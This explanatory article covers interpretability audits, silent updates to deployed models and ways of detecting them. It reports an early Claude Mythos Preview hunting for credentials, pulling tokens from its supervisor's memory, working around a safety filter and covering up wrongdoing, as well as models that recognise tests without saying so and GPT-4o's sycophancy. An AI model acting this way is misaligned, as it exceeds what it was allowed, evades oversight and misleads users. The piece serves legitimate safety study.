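# Unannounced model updates and how long an interpretability audit stays valid

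## What does an interpretability audit examine, and why is it tied to particular weights?

An interpretability audit examines an AI model's internal workings to support a claim about the model's safety or goals. In most safety tests, a tester gives the model a task and examines its output. An interpretability auditor also studies the numbers the model computes while producing that output, to try to determine which concepts the model represents and which of these drive its choices. The methods come from interpretability research, a branch of machine learning that tries to explain trained models in terms people can understand.

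An interpretability audit describes one version of one model. Companies keep changing the models they serve and sometimes tell users little or nothing about the changes, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025. The audit's findings then remain on record after the version they describe has been replaced. Whether that matters depends on what changed and how the auditors reached their findings.

### Weights, activations and snapshots

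A language model turns text into numbers, passes them through many layers of multiplication and addition, and calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or word fragment). The weights are the numbers the model multiplies by, which are set during training and stay the same from one conversation to the next. The intermediate results, called activations, change with each input.

A toy model with six weights makes the difference concrete. Suppose it decides whether a computer assistant should carry out a request. Its input is two numbers: D is 1 if the request involves deleting files, and P is 1 if the user has given permission. The model computes two activations,

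a = max(0, D − P) and b = D,

and then a score, s = b − 2a. It goes ahead if s is above zero. The weights are 1 and −1 (for a), 1 and 0 (for b), and 1 and −2 (for the score). When the user asks for a deletion without permission, a and b are both 1, the score is −1, and the model stops. With permission, a falls to 0, the score rises to 1, and the model deletes the files. The activation a therefore stands for "deleting without permission", although nobody wrote that label anywhere in the model.

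Real models get their weights in two stages. In pretraining, the developer trains the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, adjusting the weights to improve its predictions. Post-training adjusts the same weights further, by fine-tuning on examples or by reinforcement learning (rewarding some outcomes over others), and shapes how the model behaves. If post-training rewarded the toy model for finishing tasks, and this moved the last weight from −2 to −0.5, both activations would still be 1 for a deletion without permission. But the score would now be 0.5, so the internal signal would no longer stop the model from deleting the files.

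Developers save copies of a model's weights, called snapshots, during training. Snapshots of one model can differ in ways that matter for safety. A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 4.6 reports that some snapshots did better on tests related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, while others did better on tests of hacking or autonomous work. To be cautious, Anthropic counted the scores that any snapshot had achieved.

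### How auditors read a goal from activations

Goal reading means inferring what a model pursues from the concepts in its internals and how they affect its choices. A detailed public example is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company gave only to selected partners because of its skill at hacking. Early versions sometimes took reckless actions to complete a user's task, and Anthropic's researchers wanted to know what was happening inside the model during those actions.

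In one session, a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature. The model told the user that it lacked the credentials to sign. The user replied that the model had done this before. The model then searched the file system for access tokens, read the code that handled credentials, and then tried to extract tokens from the memory of the program supervising it.

To analyse such a session, researchers record the model's activations at a chosen layer as it processes each token of the text. These recordings are specific to one snapshot of the model, because the same text produces different activations when run through different weights.

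In the toy model, each activation matched one concept. In a large model, concepts are usually spread over many activations, and each activation takes part in many concepts, so the recordings are hard to interpret until researchers break them into features. A feature is a direction in the space of activations that researchers take to stand for one concept. To find features, they usually use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that learns to rewrite each set of activations as a sum of a few features, and so works as a dictionary of the model's concepts. Anthropic trained one on a layer about two thirds of the way through Mythos Preview. An SAE learns from the activations of a particular snapshot, so researchers have to check whether it fits any other snapshot.

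Anthropic's researchers also used "emotion vectors", which they derived by comparing activations across stories whose characters feel a given emotion, and "persona vectors", which they derived by a similar comparison for character traits. They also trained a copy of the model, called an activation verbalizer, to describe activations in ordinary language, but they warn that it can invent details.

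SAE features come without names, so researchers label each one by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly and the output words it makes more likely. Anthropic automated part of this for a list of worrying concepts, such as deception, by generating pairs of texts that differ in the concept and finding the features that separate them. Labels can mislead. A feature labelled "deception" may activate because the model is reading about deception or writing a story with a liar in it, and the researchers had to discard whole groups of flagged transcripts for that reason. A label also generalises about when a direction was active in one snapshot of the model, so further training can make it false.

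In the credential session, a feature for security risks and data leaks activated when the model first inspected the supervising program, and grew stronger as it scanned the memory. Features for persisting after failure and for trying a fallback method were active too. All this is correlation. To find out which features matter to the decision, researchers intervene: they add a feature's vector to the activations while the model is working, or subtract it, and sample many continuations. The technique is called steering. (Adding 1 to a in the original toy model would make it refuse a deletion that the user had permitted.)

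The labels were a poor guide to the results. Subtracting and adding the feature for "unsafe and risky code" both reduced the search for credentials. With the feature subtracted, the model never turned to the supervisor's memory and continued by ordinary means. With it added, the model flagged the task as unsafe and refused. In some other settings, moderate steering made the misbehaviour more frequent and only strong steering suppressed it. Anthropic's explanation is that the feature represents both the forbidden action and a sense that it is bad. In a related experiment, steering with "peaceful" and "relaxed" vectors made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions, though an auditor with only the labels would probably have expected it to be safer. Steering with frustration and paranoia vectors had the opposite effect.

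Intervention is also the part of an audit that depends most on the exact weights, because a feature's effect passes through every later layer. Anthropic found that a feature often influenced behaviour differently later in post-training than it had earlier, so the researchers could not explain changes in behaviour simply by features becoming more or less active. In some cases they learned more by searching the training data for the phrases and commands involved.

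The last step is to infer what the model seems to be trying to achieve. When the model hunted for credentials, Anthropic speculated that the model's desire to accomplish the user's goals outweighed its assessment of the risk. This is a modest claim about the model's goals because it covers only one kind of behaviour. A second session left much room for interpretation. A safety filter had blocked the model from writing a dangerous permission setting into a script, and the model wrote a workaround. Features for evasion and secrecy were active as it did so, but the activation verbalizer described the workaround as legitimate in the model's own framing. Anthropic reconciled the two findings by interpreting the features as representing the act of getting around a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong.

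No one can yet identify all the goals of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). The SAE for Mythos Preview covered only one layer. Much of the screening started from concepts that researchers had listed in advance, and the steering experiments tested candidates they expected to matter, so the audit could miss a goal that nobody had thought of. Auditors have uncovered an objective that other researchers had deliberately hidden in a model, but that is a narrower task than listing everything a model pursues.

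### Why behavioural tests are not enough

Goal reading is laborious and its results are partial. The main reason to do it anyway is that models increasingly recognise tests. If a model behaves well because it has noticed it is being tested, its good behaviour is weak evidence of what it will do elsewhere.

A model may say that it suspects a test, and a tester can then read this. Suspicion is harder to detect when it is what Anthropic calls unverbalized evaluation awareness, where internal evidence suggests the model is treating the situation as a test but its answer and written reasoning never mention one. The company looked for this in its automated behavioural audits of Mythos Preview, after removing scenarios that were obviously tests. Some form of awareness appeared in 7.6% of the model's turns, mostly unspoken, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. In about 2,700 turns of real coding work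 inside the company, the rate was roughly 0.3%. Rates were particularly high in scenarios about self-preservation in the face of shutdown and high-stakes scenarios about agents with great autonomy, which are the situations an audit of goals most needs to get right.

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, a later model, its internal representations appear largely able to distinguish evaluations from real use. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, the company had an investigator with interpretability tools review each audit transcript and a judge score the evidence. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of transcripts, against 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models. The 43% is not comparable with the 7.6% because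 it counts whole transcripts and comes from a different procedure. The rise is suggestive, but comparing the four models this way relies on the assumption that the tools are equally sensitive in all of them.

It is less clear how much this harms behavioural tests. Anthropic saw no obvious difference in Mythos Preview's alignment scores on the scenarios that aroused the most suspicion, and described the behavioural effects in Sonnet 5 as modest. cheema objects that the Mythos 5.2 card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

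Monitoring models in use does not fully make up for weaker tests. The usual monitor is a second AI model that reviews an agent's actions and written reasoning. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, found that several properties this monitoring relies on are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than AISI's researchers had anticipated.

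An auditor with access to a model's internals can alter them during a test, which a behavioural tester cannot do. Anthropic ran alignment evaluations on Mythos Preview while steering against the model's representations of being in a test, to see whether its conduct changed. Internal tools also have faults. Anthropic built a probe, a simple classifier that reads one property from activations, to detect test awareness, but found it noisy and only weakly correlated with the verbalizer's results.

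### Which version did Anthropic examine?

Results in the Mythos Preview card concern the final snapshot unless Anthropic states otherwise. The white-box analyses, which use the model's internals, are a stated exception. Anthropic ran them on "a variety of different early versions" and cautions that the behaviours may not fully represent the final version.

The SAE came from "a model snapshot from post-training". Anthropic does not identify that snapshot as the one its partners received, and the phrase could describe many snapshots. The activation verbalizer came from an earlier version of the model. The steering experiments on destructive actions used a previous version in which the problem was more pronounced, a reasonable choice because researchers cannot study a behaviour in a model that hardly shows it. Two episodes in which the model covered up its own wrongdoing also came from earlier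 versions, and Anthropic has not seen that behaviour in the final one.

In some comparisons, researchers cut transcripts off just before a misaligned action and had both the pretrained model and the final post-trained model continue them. Cheating on tasks and overeagerness had increased most during post-training, while deception and destructive actions had declined modestly. The published account therefore combines results from different versions of the model. Anthropic is open about this, but its explanation of destructive actions is based on experiments with a version that its partners do not use, and applying it to the version they do use requires a further argument.

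Versions of a model that share a product name can differ materially. According to the essay *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, AISI found a substantial gap in abilities between the early Mythos Preview it first reviewed and the final version. That finding does not establish whether the model's goals also changed.

Two products can also share the same weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that the two have identical weights but different safeguards. Fable, which is open to everyone, blocks more requests in areas such as biology and hacking. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for their successors. An interpretability finding about the shared weights applies to both products, but a claim about what users can get out of the products may hold for only one. The 5.1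 card also repeats the rule that results come from final snapshots unless Anthropic specifies otherwise. As Mythos Preview shows, such a rule does not settle which snapshot an SAE came from, so a developer has to name the snapshot behind each tool.

### Three questions about validity

*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) distinguishes auditing a model before deployment from monitoring it in operation and investigating incidents afterwards. An audit in this sense happens once, and people rely on it later. Its validity period is how long its findings remain true of the system the company is serving. A finding that was wrong from the start has no validity period, however little the model changes. Determining whether this period has ended involves answering three questions, which need different evidence.

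A product name is not enough to establish that the model being served is the one that was audited. If the weights are the same, findings about them still apply, although new safeguards or instructions may change how the whole system behaves.

Interpretability tools built for the old weights may fail on the new ones, as the toy model shows. Suppose an update swaps a and b, along with the weights leading into and out of them. The model behaves exactly as before on every input, so no behavioural test would reveal the swap. But an auditor who still reads the first activation as "deleting without permission" will now flag every deletion, including those the user has allowed.

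An audit's conclusion can become false while its tools keep working. When the last weight of the toy model moved from −2 to −0.5, the label on *a* stayed accurate, and an auditor's instrument would have given the same reading as before. But the signal no longer kept the model from deleting files without permission, and only a new intervention or a test of that case would have revealed this. Anthropic observed causal effects shifting during the post-training of Mythos Preview, which suggests that large models can change in this way too.

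## How do deployed models change, and what do companies disclose?

In late April 2025, ChatGPT became noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI had given the model new weights but still called it GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how a company updates a model that people are already using, and how its checks can miss an important change.

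### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and says it released five major updates over the following year that focused on personality and helpfulness. Each update involves new post-training. Researchers often test many small adjustments to training separately, then combine them into a single model and evaluate the result.

In the reinforcement-learning stage, the model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals reflect qualities such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. Their relative weighting shapes how the trained model behaves.

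The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The update also included changes meant to improve memory and bring in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

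A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.5, while user approval scores them at 0.3 and 0.9. If approval makes up a fifth of the total reward, the frank answer earns more reward, 0.70 against 0.58. If a second change raises approval's share to two fifths, the flattering answer earns more, 0.66 against 0.60, and training starts to push the model towards flattery.

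The update did well in most of OpenAI's checks before launch. Offline evaluations, which run the model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compared a small group of users given the new model with everyone else, people seemed to like it. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. Only the expert testers who try out each new model by talking to it had reservations. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had been discussing that risk for a while, and the company was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but its launch process included no test for sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the testers' concerns against the good results and chose to launch.

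OpenAI describes only checks of the model's behaviour, so its account does not show whether examining the model's internals would have caught the problem.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it edited the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a user's first message. The edit quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday 28 April OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

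Within a week, the name GPT-4o covered the old weights, the new weights, the new weights with a different prompt, and the old weights again. An audit can therefore stop being valid and later become valid again. Findings about the old weights would have applied on 23 April, would not have applied to the model users had over the weekend, and would have applied again by the end of the month.

OpenAI later wrote that it had not proactively announced the update because it expected the change to be fairly subtle, and that its release notes had contained too little information. However, Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, did tell the public about the update in a post of 25 April, quoted in Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025). OpenAI gave no new benchmark results, and developers could not yet reach the new version through the API,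 the interface other software uses to call a model. The entry for that day in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* covers memory, problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes to the way it responds", but does not mention the new reward signal or identify the snapshot.

A careful reader could therefore have learned that GPT-4o had changed and on what date, but not which version had replaced which, or that training now rewarded user approval. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) calls a change silent if the company does not publicly link it to a named version and an effective date. By that definition, the April update was silent even though the chief executive had posted about it.

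### What OpenAI promised, and what it did next

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to communicate proactively about updates to the models in ChatGPT, "whether 'subtle' or not", and to explain the known limitations of each incremental update. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch. Outsiders can check the promises about communication against the release notes, but they can hardly check those about testing and launch decisions.

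OpenAI's earlier record was poor. Its entry for a November 2024 update to GPT-4o mini is a single sentence that gives only the fact of the update and the users it reached. In August 2024 the company wrote that it would have liked to tell users exactly how GPT-4o's answers had changed, but that measuring and communicating such changes was still a research problem. This excuse is partly reasonable, because a developer that retrains a model on a mixture of signals does not automatically know what else has changed. Willison (2025), in *GPT-4o got another update in ChatGPT*, complained that the release notes for a significant update in March 2025 amounted to a single tweet, although OpenAI's notes now contain a fuller entry for that date.

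The first lapse came within five weeks of the promise. On 6 June 2025 OpenAI announced that it was withdrawing a snapshot of o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model, because its automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags. It had deployed the snapshot less than a week earlier to improve the length of responses. The notes have no entry for that deployment, so anyone relying on them learned about the update only when OpenAI announced its withdrawal.

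Another case involved no reported change to the weights. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI reduced the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spends reasoning at two of its settings, and by mistake it also reduced the time at "Extended", a setting people choose to get longer reasoning. It made a further small cut to one setting on 3 February. OpenAI corrected the mistake on 4 February, more than three weeks after making it, and the notes record all of these changes in an entry with that date.

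OpenAI has since become more consistent about announcing updates. Its *ChatGPT release notes* contain dated entries for changes to its main chat models on 28 May, 24 June, 6 August and 7 October 2026. None of these entries includes the explanation of known behavioral limitations that OpenAI had also promised. This omission matters most in the June entry, where OpenAI wrote that the model should adapt more effectively when users push back on an answer. That may be an improvement, but a model that gives way more easily could also be more sycophantic, and the entry includes no test results to help readers judge.

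On this evidence, OpenAI has largely kept its promise to announce updates but mostly not its promise to explain their limitations. One exception was a June 2025 voice mode update, which came with a warning about lower audio quality and invented sounds. The notes cannot show whether OpenAI made other updates without disclosing them.

### What can change behind a model's name

New post-training, as in the GPT-4o update, changes the weights and puts every finding of an interpretability audit in doubt. A company can also leave the weights alone and change the system around them, or point an existing model name to a different snapshot. Several of these changes can happen at once. In October 2025, OpenAI trained GPT-5 Instant to respond better to people in distress and also changed its router, the component that chooses which model answers a message. The router had been sending conversations that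 showed acute distress to slower reasoning models, and after the change it sent them to the retrained GPT-5 Instant. An auditor would have needed to know about both changes to know which weights were answering a distressed user.

Routing can send a conversation to a model other than the one audited, so that the audit's findings are still true but no longer relevant. In July 2026 OpenAI introduced GPT-5.5 Instant Mini, which answers users who have exceeded their allowance for larger models and does not appear in the model menu. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, existing GPT-5.1 conversations continued on newer models. An audit of GPT-5.1 did not cover the models that wrote the later replies.

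Editing the system prompt changes a model's input but not its weights. A dictionary of features should fit as well as it did before, but the model computes different activations and may act differently. In January 2026, OpenAI used a new system prompt to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. A finding about what the model can do would be more likely to remain valid after such an edit than a finding about what it usually does.

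Filters act on a model's inputs or outputs. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and suspended it three days later, when the US government imposed export controls. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the model's return on 1 July with a new safety classifier, a separate AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. The classifier stops the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. When it blocks a request, the service notifies the user and sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

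According to the documentation examined in *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026), the weights of Fable 5 did not change, so an interpretability finding about them was as valid on 1 July as on 9 June. But the finding did not describe the answers that Opus 4.8 now gave in Fable's place, and the new classifier made such answers more common in coding, where agents do much of their consequential work.

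Some changes fix bugs. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI reported in its *Changelog* for developers that a bug in image encoding had degraded how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna understood images. It had released both models three days earlier. OpenAI fixed the bug without changing the models' names and used the changelog entry to advise developers who use images to rerun their evaluations.

Numerical precision is harder to classify. To save memory and computing power, a company can quantize a model, which means rounding each weight so that it can be stored with fewer bits. Abraham and Bucknall count this as a change to the model, and it does alter the weights, though without further training. Precision can also vary between companies that serve the same model. Together AI, a hosting company, discloses that it serves OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in a compact format called MXFP4, while its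 competitor Groq does not disclose the precision it uses. An auditor who studied the activations at one precision would have to check that the findings hold at another.

A provider can also redirect a model name to a different snapshot. Names that can be redirected are called aliases, while a pinned name should always refer to the same snapshot. The name deepseek-chat has been available since May 2024, and Abraham and Bucknall counted ten documented releases behind it in nineteen months. The Chinese company DeepSeek once upgraded both deepseek-chat and deepseek-coder to the same model, so that software written for either name would keep working. Aliases exist mainly for this convenience, but they also mean that software can switch to different weights without its owner changing any code.

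OpenAI's alias chat-latest works similarly. OpenAI moved it to new snapshots on 24 June, 6 August and 7 October 2026, and told developers that it would update the snapshot regularly. The changelog entries give dates but do not identify the new snapshots, so an auditor who had tested chat-latest could tell when the findings might have stopped applying, but not exactly which weights had replaced the ones tested.

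A model name that includes a version number can also start leading to a different model. On 8 October 2026, Google began sending requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash. Facchini notes that Google announced the redirect in its changelog and that the older name still works only because it leads to the newer model.

Facchini divides these cases by whether the name still refers to the same model. "Version drift" is a change in how a provider serves an unchanged model, such as a new filter, and "product drift" is the replacement or withdrawal of the model. The terms are easy to mix up because the version stays the same in version drift. The distinction is useful for interpretability because findings about the weights still apply to the named model after version drift but not after product drift.

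### Can an outsider match a served model to its evaluation?

Abraham and Bucknall built the Silent Updates Scorecard to measure how much of this companies disclose, and applied it to nine companies that serve their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. Its 29 questions cover topics such as version names, changelogs, retirement policies and the link between safety evaluations and deployed versions. Some answers earn up to three points, and the maximum total is 37. Scores ranged from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI, with a mean of 16.4.

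Seven of the nine companies publish quantitative safety results, six compare the safety of successive versions, and all nine offer model names that include some kind of version or date. But only two publish a list of the snapshots their aliases currently point to, and only two explicitly flag safety-relevant changes in their changelogs. None of the seven companies that also run a chatbot discloses which dated snapshot it uses. Most importantly, Abraham and Bucknall found no company that lets outsiders confirm that the model served through its API is the one in its published evaluation.

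OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 reports safety scores for models named gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. Developers can call a dated snapshot named gpt-5-2025-08-07. The card does not match its model names to dated snapshots, so a reader cannot tell which snapshot produced the scores.

Anthropic came closest to passing. It gives recent models fixed identifiers, and its card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that it ran the evaluations on the final released snapshot, although some results on dangerous capabilities are the highest from several internal snapshots. Abraham and Bucknall still gave it no credit for a verifiable match, because the model name in an API response is the company's own assertion. A reader who trusts Anthropic's labels could reasonably say that most of the link between the evaluated and deployed models exists. The zero therefore combines two problems. It would take almost no effort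 for any company to name the snapshot it evaluated, but proving to a sceptic that this snapshot is the one now running requires technical tools that the large developers do not offer.

Disclosure about interpretability is worse than the scores suggest. The Scorecard covers safety evaluations in general, and Anthropic earned its partial credit for a statement about the final snapshot that covers evaluations of the released model. Anthropic's internal analyses of Mythos Preview used several earlier versions that it did not identify. Even if the API matched the final snapshot perfectly, an outsider could not connect those analyses to the model in use.

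Replicate, a company in the study that hosts other developers' models, shows that identifying exact versions is practical. It labels each version with a content hash, a short string computed from the version's files. Changing even one weight produces a different hash, and older versions remain available under their own hashes. An evaluator who notes the hash during a test can later check whether Replicate is still offering exactly the same files. Hashes would also reveal changes that behavioural tests cannot, such as swapping *a* and *b* in the toy model, which leaves every answer the same.

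A developer could publish a hash of a model's files without revealing the weights, so secrecy is a weak reason not to. But users would still have to trust that the company is running the files it hashed. A hash also doesn't measure the size of a change, since a trivial edit alters it as completely as months of retraining. If it covers only the weights, it won't change when the company introduces a new system prompt or filter.

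In Abraham and Bucknall's study, one person scored all the companies. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score the companies independently, so the study doesn't measure how closely two raters would agree. The total also depends on how many points each question carries. The zeros are more reliable than the mean because the researchers tried to disprove each one by searching documentation and archived pages for counterexamples. The study measured only what companies make public, much of it as of May 2026, so a low score is not evidence that a company keeps poor records internally.

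Companies' terms of service may restrict outsiders who want to fill the gap with their own tests. Abraham and Bucknall judged that six of the nine companies restrict benchmarking. Cohere's terms are the most explicit, prohibiting access "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". The other five prohibit using their services to build competing products, which a company could interpret broadly to cover an unwelcome evaluation. Such a clause doesn't obviously apply to an academic auditor, so the count of six is best read as the number of companies whose terms could give them grounds to object.

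### Notice periods and contracts

If companies reliably warned of changes, some of this checking would be unnecessary. Alongside a repeated bias audit of several models, Facchini classified 43 passages from the public documentation and terms of five developers and Together AI, as they stood on 29 October 2026. The notice these companies say they will give before withdrawing a generally available model ranges from none to six months.

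| Company | Stated minimum notice | What happened to models in Facchini's study |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | Three months' notice for gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 |
| Mistral | 6 months | Three months' notice for mistral-large-2411 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | claude-fable-5-1 remained active |
| Google | None for stable models | About three and a half months' notice for gemini-2.0-flash |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks, or 3 days for a redirect | DeepSeek-V3.1 left its standard service on 14 May 2026 |

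Facchini could compare a stated notice period with actual practice in only two cases, and in both the company gave half the notice it had stated. OpenAI's policy allows a shorter period for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason for this one. Two cases are too few to establish how often companies give less notice than they state, but they show that an auditor cannot safely plan around the stated period.

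The contracts offer less than the documentation. Facchini found no contract that guarantees a stable model or an announcement of changes, and every company reserves the right to alter or discontinue its service. Anthropic's 60 days, for example, appear in its documentation, which it can edit at any time, but not in its commercial terms. Large customers may have negotiated better terms in private agreements, which the study did not cover. Facchini was the only person to code the passages, with help from a language model, but published the list so others can check it.

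Anthropic also states that it will preserve the weights of its models for as long as the company exists. This would let Anthropic compare the snapshot that an auditor examined with a later one, but it does not keep the audit valid.

Pinned names are the strongest protection the companies offer. Four of the six provide them, but only Anthropic promises without restriction that the model behind the name will stay the same. Even that promise doesn't cover infrastructure, routing, safety filters or default settings. OpenAI says that it changes its infrastructure configuration a few times a year and that this can alter the output of an unchanged model.

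Companies usually give a date when they replace or withdraw a model, in a changelog or on a list of retired models, but mostly don't when they change how they serve an unchanged model. The return of Fable 5 was the only dated case of such a change that Facchini described. An auditor could read every public document about a pinned model and still not know when the system around it changed. Researchers have begun to use statistical tests to monitor the only remaining evidence, the model's answers.

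## Can outsiders detect an unannounced change?

A language model can answer the same question differently even when nobody has changed it. To detect an unannounced update, an outsider therefore has to show that the model's answers have changed by more than chance would explain.

Early research looked for large differences. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5 became much better at the same task. GPT-4 also became less willing to answer sensitive questions. These results showed how much a service could change in three months, but OpenAI had already labelled the versions as different. An unannounced change is harder to find because the tester doesn't know when it happened, and it may be much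 smaller.

### Comparing two sets of answers

Researchers treat the problem as a hypothesis test. For a given prompt and settings, a model has a probability distribution over possible answers, and each answer is a draw from it. The tester collects one set of answers now and another later. The p-value is the probability that, if both sets came from the same distribution, chance would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. If it falls below a threshold chosen beforehand, often 5%, the tester concludes that something has changed.

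Testers can compare many features of the answers. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) had models write thousands of fictional reviews, news stories and tweets, then compared properties such as sentiment and range of vocabulary. Tests like this can tell models apart but need a lot of text. One project that ran benchmarks on five models four times a day stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

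### Tracking log probabilities

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cheaper measurement. Along with each token, some APIs return the logarithms of the model's few highest token probabilities. (A probability of 0.5 has a log probability of −0.69, and more likely tokens have values closer to zero.) These values reveal part of the distribution from which the token was sampled. Fine-tuning usually adjusts all of a model's weights, so it should shift these values slightly on almost any prompt. The researchers send only the letter "x" and ask for one token in reply.

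Log probabilities fluctuate even when the model has not changed. The provider's computers process many users' requests together, and the mix of requests slightly alters the arithmetic. Successive requests may also run on different hardware. The test therefore compares averages over several replies.

The tester sends the prompt N times on each of two occasions. An API may return only the top 5 to 20 tokens, so a token that appears in one reply can be missing from another. In that case the tester fills the gap with the lowest value in the reply, since the true value can't be higher. The next step is to average each token's log probability on each occasion. The test statistic, S, is the average size of the change across all n tokens:

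S = (|change in token 1's average| + … + |change in token n's average|) / n

Suppose an API returns values for just two tokens, "Hello" and "Hi", and the tester sends four requests on Monday and four on Tuesday.

| Token | Monday's replies | Average | Tuesday's replies | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hello" | −0.69, −0.71, −0.70, −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.79, −0.81, −0.80, −0.80 | −0.80 |
| "Hi" | −1.21, −1.19, −1.20, −1.20 | −1.20 | −1.09, −1.11, −1.10, −1.10 | −1.10 |

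Both averages moved by 0.10, so S is 0.10. To check whether that is a large change, the tester runs a permutation test, which shuffles the eight replies into two new groups of four and computes S again. If the model had stayed the same, the labels "Monday" and "Tuesday" would be arbitrary, and shuffled groups would often differ as much as the real ones. But swapping one reply between the days cuts S to about 0.05, and swapping two brings it close to zero. Of the 70 possible groupings, only the real one and the same split with the days reversed reach 0.10, so the p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03.

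With three replies a day, there would be only 20 groupings, and the p-value could never fall below 0.10, however large the change. Chauvin and colleagues used ten replies per occasion in their experiments. That allows 184,756 groupings, so the method uses a random sample of them.

To measure accuracy, the researchers made 58 altered versions of each of five small open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download). They fine-tuned some, deleted weights from others, and added random noise to the rest. They scored each method by its AUC, the chance that it gives a higher reading to a randomly chosen changed model than to an unchanged one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1.

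| Method | AUC | Cost of hourly monitoring for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions from a standard benchmark | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparing 50-token responses to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

The margin of error is too wide to show that log-probability tracking is more accurate overall than the algebra questions, but at GPT-4.1's prices, tracking costs less than a two-thousandth as much. It is also better at finding small changes. When the researchers deleted weights from a model, tracking reliably detected the loss of one in every 1,024. The algebra questions reliably detected the change only when at least one in 16 weights was gone, and the comparison of longer responses only when at least half were.

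All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it trains only a small add-on to the weights. In one model, 256 steps of LoRA moved the weights about as far as a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers used the same low learning rate for both, so a company that used a higher rate for LoRA would leave clearer traces. The distance the weights move determines how easy a change is to detect, but it doesn't measure how much the change affects behaviour.

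### What hourly monitoring found

The low price let Chauvin and colleagues monitor 189 endpoints (each one model as served by one company) every hour for more than four months. To avoid false positives, they flagged a change only when S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models.

Companies that host open-weight models can change the precision or the software, or substitute another model, even though the published weights stay the same. The imbalance between providers also partly reflects which endpoints the researchers could monitor, because most of them belonged to hosts of open-weight models. But it remains after adjusting for monitoring time. OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure together had three suspected changes in about 11 endpoint-years of monitoring, while the other providers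 had 34 in about 32, roughly four times the rate.

The changes are only suspected because the researchers could not verify them. They asked some of the providers about them. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to share details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

OpenAI's endpoints had no suspected changes in almost seven endpoint-years, but this is weak evidence that nothing changed. The company changes its infrastructure periodically, and any such changes during the study probably affected the reply to "x" too little to set off the alarm. OpenAI's *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* describes a code called system_fingerprint, which identifies the combination of weights, infrastructure and other settings behind a response. A new code can alert users to a change without any statistics. However, users have to trust OpenAI to report the code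 correctly, and they can't tell from it whether the weights or the hardware changed.

### Interfaces that hide log probabilities

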